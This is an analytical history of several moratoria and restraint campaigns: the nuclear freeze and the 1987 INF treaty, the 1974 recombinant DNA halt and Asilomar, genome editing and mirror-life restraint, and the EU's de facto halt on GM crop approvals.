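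Reagan also said in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the freeze movement, citing articles in *Reader's Digest* as part of his evidence. The FBI had found that the Soviet Union did not direct or control the movement, and the government released a version of the FBI's report in March 1983.

Other officials looked for ways to divide the freeze's supporters. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) quotes a memorandum that called abortion a "public relations goldmine", because it could split the Catholic bishops over whether abortion or the freeze mattered more to the church. The White House hoped evangelical Christians would help too, apparently unaware that evangelicals favoured the freeze by about three to one.

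The administration probably gained more by offering alternatives. In May 1982 Reagan proposed talks on deep cuts in long-range weapons, which let him say that a freeze did not go far enough. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield that he said might make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

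Santese argues that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile shield, was hard for the campaign to oppose because it was only a research project and Reagan described its purpose in the movement's own language. Gallup last polled on the freeze in September 1984, and later asked about the missile shield instead. The physicist Edward Teller recommended defensive technology to Reagan in July 1982, partly as a response to the freeze, but that does not prove that Reagan adopted the idea for the same reason.

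### The dispute over indirect influence

The freeze campaign did not win its demand, but several scholars think it changed American policy in other ways. Wittner and Maar argue that it pushed Reagan towards milder language and serious arms talks. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 book on protest and American arms control policy.

The evidence that the freeze campaign had an effect is strongest for Reagan's language, where both the timing and internal papers support it. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after the freeze reached Congress, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." White House aide James Cicconi advised adopting "freeze language" to win the propaganda battle.

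There is also decent evidence that public pressure brought forward the talks on long-range weapons. Santese finds that the group set up to fight the freeze discussed the ideas behind Reagan's May 1982 proposal. Reagan made that proposal sixteen months after taking office, before his arms build-up was complete. Congress also had leverage over Reagan because it controlled funding. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles but got 50, and senators expected progress on arms control in return for funding even those. McFarlane said that getting the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". After the 1984 election, George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations.

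However, a separate campaign had fought the MX for years, so the freeze deserves only part of the credit for the cut. Much of Wittner's other evidence comes from interviews and memoirs in which officials explained their decisions many years later. Some of the historians are not neutral. David Cortright, who also credits the movement, directed SANE in those years.

Peterson takes the opposite view, that the White House treated the freeze as a problem for the next election and never seriously considered the proposal. In Peterson's account, military spending kept rising, the movement lost its force before the 1984 campaign, and it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. The evidence is a large set of White House memoranda, which contain a lot about Catholic voters and press coverage and very little about the merits of a freeze.

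These memoranda show why officials responded, but opening talks to protect the president's re-election was still a response. Almost all the memoranda date from 1982, so they cannot establish what influenced his second term. Peterson's claim that the movement declined is better supported. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Maar's later book, Cortright (2022) replies that membership of SANE and other groups kept growing after 1984, but he accepts that the freeze campaign itself lost momentum.

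Other explanations give the protesters a smaller part. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since 1945, when he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them, and he may have meant all along to negotiate once he had built up American forces. His vice-president and successor, George H. W. Bush, said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that the government had not listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd". Maar objects that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control, and thinks only domestic pressure made them reconsider. Several former Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that American military strength had intimidated them.

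### The zero option and the 1987 treaty

Both sides of this dispute cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty began as the "zero option", a proposal that some of its designers did not want the Soviet Union to accept. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the cruise and Pershing II missiles due to go to Europe in 1983 if the Soviet Union removed all its own intermediate-range missiles.

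Its author was Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who opposed most arms control. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes Perle's recollection that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". It also quotes Thomas Graham, an official at the government's arms control agency, who called the proposal "a formula for stalemate", in which the government would look reasonable, the Soviet Union would refuse, and the missiles would go to Europe as planned.

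The proposal was also a response to protesters. Reagan said it came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where huge crowds were marching against the missiles. On the night of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from the movement's banners, which rejected both American and Soviet missiles.

This is good evidence that protest influenced the proposal, but the protesters were mostly European. The American freeze campaign was barely in the national news in November 1981, and the administration was much more worried about Europe. The European demand was also narrower, because it covered a few types of missile, while the freeze covered every nuclear weapon either country might build.

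Protest alone did not produce a treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option, the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the talks broke down. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At first he would accept a deal on these missiles only if it came with limits on Reagan's missile shield, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. According to notes of a Politburo meeting, he called the change "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Shultz thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to retreat from an offer it had defended for years. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December.

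The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

Gorbachev was probably indispensable, since his predecessors had not accepted the same offer. Wittner replies that the peace movement had influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. The Politburo notes support this more strongly than a memoir would, because they date from the time. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want a deal, and he may have cited world opinion to persuade his colleagues to accept a concession. One can say with confidence only that protest led a reluctant government to make an offer, which it then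 found too embarrassing to withdraw.

Wittner goes further and says the freeze campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s, when the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is an overstatement, because the United States first deployed the Trident II missile in 1990 and received its first B-2 bomber in 1993. It did stop making plutonium parts for new warheads in 1989, but that was because safety and environmental problems had shut the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado.

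### Testing as a separate demand

Congress eventually made one part of the freeze law by cutting off money for nuclear tests. At its 1985 conference, the campaign had taken up the idea of a "quick freeze", in which Congress would use its control of spending to stop weapons development piece by piece. Cortright credits the campaign and its allies with the cut-off.

In 1986 the House voted to stop all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, but it dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Both houses passed a stronger version in 1992. One of its main sponsors was Senator Mark Hatfield, who had introduced the freeze resolution ten years earlier. President Bush opposed the restriction but signed the spending bill that contained it. The law halted tests for nine months, then permitted up to 15 more before October 1996, mostly to check that warheads were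 safe. After that, it banned tests unless another country carried one out. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and carried out none of the 15 permitted tests. The moratorium lasted more than three decades.

This comparison is useful because it holds the campaign and the country constant. Testing was the narrowest of the three activities Forsberg wanted to freeze, and the easiest for outsiders to detect. Because a test is a distinct event, a ban on testing didn't require deciding whether a fighter aircraft counted as a nuclear weapon. Congress could also stop American tests by refusing to fund them, without waiting for the president to negotiate a treaty.

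But a narrow demand was not enough while the Cold War continued. A halt to testing was just as narrow a demand in 1986 as in 1992, yet Reagan refused even to negotiate a complete test ban. By 1992 the Soviet Union had announced its own halt and then dissolved, and the United States had no new warheads in production that needed testing. The armed forces and weapons laboratories still wanted to test, but they had much less to lose by stopping. The narrow scope of the demand made it possible for Congress to act once the military value of testing had fallen.

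The freeze movement could not win a binding halt to anything in 1983, when its marches and referendums were still recent. Congress passed the testing law nine years later, long after the mass protests had ended, when a smaller group of lobbyists and sympathetic members was pushing for it. The movement had helped to recruit those people, so its mass support was still useful. But a large majority in the polls was not enough to win the broad demand for a freeze, and it was not needed to win the narrower demand on testing.

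Some campaigners still prefer the broad demand. The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) calls for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to developing and deploying more nuclear weapons. It addresses all nine current nuclear-armed states, whereas Forsberg needed two governments to agree.

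## Consent of the researchers: the recombinant DNA moratorium

Hardly any of the nuclear freeze's millions of supporters designed or built nuclear weapons. The recombinant DNA moratorium, by contrast, was a request from researchers to their own field. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere, themselves included, to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. No law required anyone to agree, but there is no record of a laboratory defying the request in the seven months before the scientists met to decide what to do next.

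### Gene splicing and the feared hazard

Genes are stretches of DNA, the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They called the result recombinant DNA. To copy a foreign gene, they attached it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with the rest of their DNA as they multiply. They then put the plasmid into E. coli, a gut bacterium that laboratories had used for decades. Companies later used the method to make human insulin in vats of bacteria and to genetically modify crops.

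The alarm began over an experiment that was proposed but never carried out. According to Yi (2025), Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, proposed putting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that people doing such work might swallow the altered E. coli. Because E. coli lives in the human intestine, the bacteria might settle there and spread genes that cause cancer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

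In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, where it copied itself and worked. Other biologists began asking for plasmids. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and quotes him as saying, "I was really shocked." Scientists at a conference in the summer of 1973 had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

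### What the Berg letter asked

Berg's committee published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it, or combining resistances in ways not found in nature;
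- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The signatories asked only for caution about a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. They wrote that such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly", partly because animal cells may contain hidden viral sequences. Biologists had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into E. coli and could continue. The letter was much narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that later accounts often describe. A biologist could usually tell from a written plan whether an experiment was on the list.

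The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. It called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that they had little data and were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium and on what terms. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but now opposed new restrictions. The lawyers warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits if their experiments made someone ill, which probably helped the case for rules.

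Most participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that the work should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment uses weakened bacteria and plasmids that cannot survive or spread if they escape.

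| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that draws air into the room, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria |
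| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria | Making a dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
| Too high for existing facilities | Postpone the experiment | Copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

The conference replaced the halt with a graded set of rules, although it kept a ban on the last group. NIH turned the principle into detailed guidelines, issued in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

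The rules loosened as evidence accumulated. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Two years later, NIH scientists directly tested one of the fears behind the Berg letter and reported that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1979 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. Berg and his co-signers had never asked for lasting restraint, and their demand did not produce it for most of the work.

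### Why researchers obeyed

The National Library of Medicine calls the halt "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, and the experiments needed little equipment. But a university biologist would have gained little from breaking the halt, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach. Publication therefore made the halt fairly verifiable in open science, though not in secret weapons work. The Soviet biological weapons programme was expanding in the same years, and one of its aims was to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. It is unclear whether the programme attempted any of the deferred experiments during the halt.

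The small number of laboratories made agreement easier in 1974. Several of the leading ones, including Cohen's and Boyer's, were represented among the signatories, and Cohen asked scientists who wanted his plasmid to promise not to use it for the experiments that worried him. But the number of laboratories was growing quickly, so small numbers would not have made the agreement last. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that scientists from twelve other countries attended Asilomar.

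Shared funding better explains why researchers obeyed the 1976 guidelines than why they obeyed the 1974 letter. NIH paid for most American recombinant DNA research and could withdraw grants, but in 1974 it had no guidelines to enforce. It later took away some of the funding of Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, after he gave patients recombinant DNA without approval in 1980.

The halt was also short, about as long as the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested from AI laboratories in 2023, and biologists had plenty of permitted experiments to do in the meantime. In July 1974 they could not have known that most of the halt would end in seven months, but they knew that a meeting was planned for early 1975. The short length and the planned meeting probably together made the halt easier to accept.

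The Berg letter's terms for ending the halt also mattered. The letter asked for a halt until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. At Asilomar, scientists still found the hazards "extremely difficult" to evaluate, but weakened bacteria offered a way to meet the second condition. If the letter had required evidence of safety, the halt might have lasted until the virus experiments of 1979, and more people would have had reason to break it.

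Commercial pressure was slight. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application yet, but Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. In early 1977, university researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. These events suggest that money and rivalry would have made a longer halt harder to maintain.

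The simplest explanation for why researchers obeyed the moratorium is that some of them had demanded it themselves. Consent is a poor predictor if it is measured after everyone has agreed, as is states' commitment to a weapons ban. A better predictor is how many leading laboratories support a demand before it is published. Several supported the Berg letter, and they gave up experiments they could otherwise have done within months.

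### Cambridge and Congress

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, outsiders made the demand. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory there in 1976. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended.

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied, although many of their scientists thought the halt unnecessary. A review board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, spent months questioning experts. It recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February 1977. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that no local controls became law. The city did not need every researcher's consent, because the universities could not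 quickly move their laboratories outside the city.

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have extended federal rules to private companies, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the work. Scientists lobbied hard against the strictest bills, citing new evidence that the risks were smaller than they had feared. Legislators also disagreed about whether cities such as Cambridge could set stricter rules than the federal government.

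Researchers who had accepted a halt they designed themselves helped defeat bills that would have imposed outside regulation. The bills also failed for other reasons, and the researchers' opposition was not necessarily selfish, since the evidence had changed. But the episode suggests that people who consent to a temporary halt may not consent to permanent outside control.

### The criticism of Asilomar

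Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and then to lift it. The public, which would have borne part of the risk, had no vote. The organisers had also limited the meeting's agenda mainly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Participants therefore said little about which uses of the research society should want.

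The organisers argue in their defence that four days were barely enough to settle the urgent technical question, and that a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement. They also invited journalists, who reported the arguments to the public. Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer, went further in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) and credited the conference with beginning an exceptional era of public discussion of science policy. From 1979, NIH's advisory committee included more people from outside the field.

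This defence is persuasive on laboratory safety, because Cambridge residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists when they examined the issue for themselves. It is weaker on the wider questions, because the scientists had set the terms of the public debate before it began, and the Cambridge board also concentrated on safety. The omission of biological weapons looks especially unfortunate given that the Soviet Union was developing them at the time.

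Some scientists drew the opposite lesson, that speaking up had brought them too much public attention. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, recounts a March 1977 television interview in which a journalist asked Berg whether he regretted raising the alarm. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he was unsure whether he would do the same again.

### Heritable genome editing

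Editing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm can change a child and that child's descendants. By 2015 a cheap and precise tool called CRISPR had made this plausible, and scientists including Berg publicly discouraged attempts to do it in people. McElheny (2015), in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, used the recombinant DNA controversy to warn against letting irrationality derail the new debate. The scientists' appeal did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV.

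In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They asked governments to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use of embryo editing if it gave public notice, weighed the case openly and found broad agreement among its citizens. The proposal exempted laboratory research on embryos that would never become children, and treatments that change only the patient's own body.

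Governments did not jointly commit to this moratorium, although dozens already prohibited the practice. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who had announced plans to edit embryos to prevent deafness, did not go ahead after the health ministry called the idea premature. In the seven years after He's announcement, no one else's project produced a confirmed birth.

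This is a good record, but the scientists' appeal deserves only part of the credit. The procedure is still unsafe, many countries forbid it, and parents can often avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos instead. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that consent is much weaker when a single defector can do what everyone else has agreed not to do. Commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, while three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field asked for a ten-year moratorium.

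### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse them all. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might manage it in ten to thirty years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that immune systems might fail to stop mirror bacteria, because they recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. The paper also argued that viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and that many predators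 might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, spread through the environment, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Laboratory safeguards would not be enough, the paper argued, because someone else could repeat the work without them.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," published in *Science* in 2024, mainly demanded that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It called on authorities to forbid research with that aim and on funders to refuse to pay for it. It also recommended preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It proposed no new limits on most research into synthetic cells or on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

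Kate Adamala, the article's lead author, had worked towards mirror cells herself, as Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports. She later said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in mirror cells had agreed not to make them, according to a news story in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

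Funders have also become more cautious, though to different degrees. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work on mirror cells in 2019, and Chinese and European public funders supported related projects. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that researchers had scaled back or abandoned such projects and that several American funders had ruled out supporting the creation of mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

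Formal adoption of a moratorium on mirror life is further behind. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But in February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one. Supporters of the ban wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and called for durable policy. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is still preparing recommendations for governments and scientific institutions.

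So far researchers have given up much less under this restraint than they did under the 1974 halt. The Berg letter stopped experiments that were ready to begin, while the warning about mirror life concerns an organism that nobody can yet build and that would offer few benefits. The restraint may also have to last for decades, and some of the science behind it is uncertain. Fady wants laboratory tests of whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, which researchers could run without making the bacteria.

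The most difficult boundary concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says some scientists consider it a red line. Others want to develop it for use outside cells. It would also give companies something to sell, which a mirror bacterium would not.

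## Control of markets and sites: opposition to genetically modified crops

The biologists who accepted the 1974 halt on gene splicing ran the experiments themselves. By the 1990s companies were selling seeds made with the same technique and did not intend to stop. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops therefore put pressure on institutions whose cooperation the companies needed, such as governments that licensed the seed and shops that sold the food.

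This kind of campaign can win without an international agreement. A supermarket that drops an ingredient may gain customers from chains that keep it, whereas a state that gives up a weapon alone may endanger itself. A government can also refuse sites on its territory, and so can a town, as American communities have done in local votes on data centres. The method's weakness is that closing one market leaves the others open.

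### Food scares and supermarkets

Most of the disputed crops carried a bacterial gene that let them survive a weedkiller or made them poisonous to insects. These traits helped farmers but gave shoppers no obvious benefit. In April 1996 the European Union (EU) approved imports of a weedkiller-tolerant soya from Monsanto, an American company, and the first shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya.

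The timing was bad for Monsanto, because in March 1996 the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. The disease damaged trust in the officials who were now vouching for GM food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

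Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups, religious organisations and some farmers led the campaign. They blocked ships, handed out leaflets at supermarkets and staged small protests that attracted a lot of press coverage. They seem never to have held a march as large as those for the nuclear freeze.

Iceland, a frozen-food chain, was the first British chain to concede. In March 1998 it promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-label products, starting in May. Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) notes that many in the industry thought nobody could guarantee GM-free soya, but Iceland had found suppliers, mainly American, that would keep GM and non-GM soya separate.

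Other chains followed in 1999, after newspapers took up the claims of Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who said GM potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiment flawed. Tesco, the largest chain, was the last big one to respond to public concern, according to The Independent. Just over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize. Farmers Weekly's *Sainsbury's eliminates GM food* (1999) reports that Sainsbury's had to check more than 12,000 products with over 1,000 suppliers. The work was tedious, but the chains lost hardly any products because conventional soya and maize were still available.

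Few customers had asked for the change. According to The Conversation, Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary inquiry that its customers had demanded it, then admitted under questioning that the share who had was rather small. Even fewer customers wanted GM food. British shoppers had earlier bought plenty of a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, so many of them were probably indifferent. Supermarkets therefore had little reason to offend a vocal minority by continuing to sell GM food.

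### The halt in approvals

The EU approved no GM crops for about six years after April 1998, although it never formally adopted a moratorium. Approving a disputed crop required 62 of the member states' 87 votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, enough to block approval, announced they would suspend new authorisations. In their statement, reproduced in eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), they demanded rules on labelling and tracing and referred to the need "to restore public and market confidence".

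BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reports that EU environment ministers rejected French and Greek calls for an official moratorium but expected no approvals until a new licensing law was ready. The German minister, Jürgen Trittin, called this a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). CORDIS reported at the time that the European Commission, the EU's executive, opposed a general suspension. The Commission could have approved crops itself when member states deadlocked, but it did not do so during the halt.

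The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. By then the five governments had got the rules they wanted. Food producers had to label any ingredient with more than 0.9 per cent GM content and keep records that traced it through the supply chain. The rules applied even to refined oils in which no modified DNA remained, but not to meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed.

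Several countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved. The EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two types of maize, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU was unlikely to take legal action soon. According to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005), the Commission asked ministers in June 2005 to lift national restrictions on eight products, and they rejected all eight proposals. A 2015 law let governments refuse cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions used the law.

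The difference in what farmers plant is enormous.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land planted with GM crops in 2018 | About 0.12 million hectares, nearly all in Spain | About 75 million hectares |
| Crops available to farmers | One insect-resistant maize | Many varieties of maize, soya, cotton, sugar beet and other crops |
| GM food labels | Compulsory since the late 1990s, with stricter rules since 2004 | Compulsory since 2022 |

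MON810, the maize still grown in Europe, was approved in April 1998, just before the halt. The EU later approved a potato called Amflora for industrial starch, but its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in 2012 and an EU court annulled the approval the next year.

Opponents also attacked the sites where companies tested new crops. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Activists destroyed many of the plots, often secretly, because they wanted to make future trials more expensive rather than attract publicity. Security for one later British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. But the vandalism cannot explain the whole decline in trials, because companies also had less reason to run them once they could not sell the resulting crops.

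### The United States and the company retreats

American campaigners used many of the same arguments with far less success. *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012) explains that US regulators treated GM crops as "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones and often required only a notification. In 2000, tests found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. This led to a large recall and a debate about regulation, but public anger soon faded.

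Campaigns for mandatory labels also struggled. Californians rejected one such proposal in 2012 by about 51 per cent to 49, after food and biotechnology companies spent roughly five times as much as its supporters. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, but within a month Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that let companies use a scannable code instead of words. Without labels, American shoppers could not easily avoid GM food, and supermarkets could not tell how many wanted to.

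Campaigners did better in the few American markets that depended on large or foreign buyers. Monsanto withdrew its beetle-resistant potato in 2001, a year after McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers they did not want it. Foreign buyers also influenced Monsanto's decision in May 2004 to shelve a weedkiller-tolerant wheat, which US regulators had not banned. North American farmers export much of their wheat, and many feared that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse the whole harvest if GM grain got into it.

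Monsanto made its best-known concession in October 1999, when its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to sell crops that produced sterile seeds, a technology critics called "Terminator". Farmers in poor countries often replant seed from their own harvest, and campaigners said sterile crops would force them to buy new seed every year. The technology was still years from sale, so the promise cost Monsanto no existing income. No company has since sold such seeds, so the promise has amounted to a lasting, though voluntary, preemptive ban.

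The pressure also affected investment. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe large companies cutting their spending on agriculture, concentrating on a few crops or selling their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies by Weber, Rao and Thomas, concludes that protest in an earlier dispute over genetically engineered medicines weakened biotechnology's supporters inside the firms and made the technology's prospects look less certain. Some firms then shifted investment away from projects in Germany and others did not, depending on how each made decisions.

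### Why Europe and America diverged

The evidence is weak for the popular explanation that the opposition was protectionist, driven by European farmers and chemical companies that wanted to keep out American competitors. Stephan points out that European biotechnology companies such as Bayer and Syngenta sold GM products abroad and lost a home market, and that French farm leaders at first saw the crops as an advantage. Most farmers turned against the crops only after consumers did. Farm interests better explain why agriculture put up so little resistance to the opposition than how the opposition began.

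Trigger events such as mad cow disease explain only some of the timing. A large majority of Europeans already considered agricultural biotechnology harmful before the food scares of the late 1990s, according to a 1994 study that Stephan cites. Austria had no recorded case of mad cow disease until 2001, yet it banned a GM maize in early 1997, and more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering that spring. News of the British crisis may still have alarmed Austrians, but their own regulators had not failed them in the same way.

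Lawsuits delayed GM crops in both France and the United States. In 1998 Greenpeace persuaded France's highest administrative court to suspend the approval of a GM maize, but the European Court of Justice later ruled that France generally had to follow the EU's decision. In 2007 an American judge stopped farmers from planting GM alfalfa, but the Supreme Court overturned the nationwide ban in 2010. Lawsuits therefore do not explain why the halt on GM crops lasted in Europe but not in the United States.

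The structure of the food industry is a stronger explanation. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) calls it a primary reason the European movement was so effective. A few chains dominated food retailing in countries like Britain, and they sold many products under their own names, so a dispute over one ingredient threatened their reputation for everything they sold. Once one chain had promised GM-free food, its rivals looked careless if they didn't do the same. American food retailing was less concentrated. The withdrawn potato supports this explanation, because it failed under American regulators and with American consumers when its market depended on a few large buyers.

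Political rules also helped European campaigners. American states had little say over federal approvals, while five European governments could together deny a crop the votes it needed, and several of the five had Green parties in office or other sympathetic ministers. Campaigners could lobby several governments, and each one they won over made a blocking minority more likely. The retail and political explanations are connected, since ministers could see from the supermarkets' decisions that approving new crops would please few voters.

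Stephan thinks both explanations leave out why Europeans objected in the first place, and attributes the objections to culture and moral values. People in European focus groups seldom talked about "risk" and more often discussed danger or whether the technology was right. Stephan may well be right, but cultural explanations are easy to construct once the outcome is known. Culture alone also doesn't explain why British shoppers bought the tomato purée in 1996 but supermarkets dropped it in 1999, since British culture was the same in both years.

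### Trade disputes, animal feed and Golden Rice

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the case began, and had caused "undue delays", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel found such delays for 24 products and insufficient scientific support for the national bans, according to IISD.

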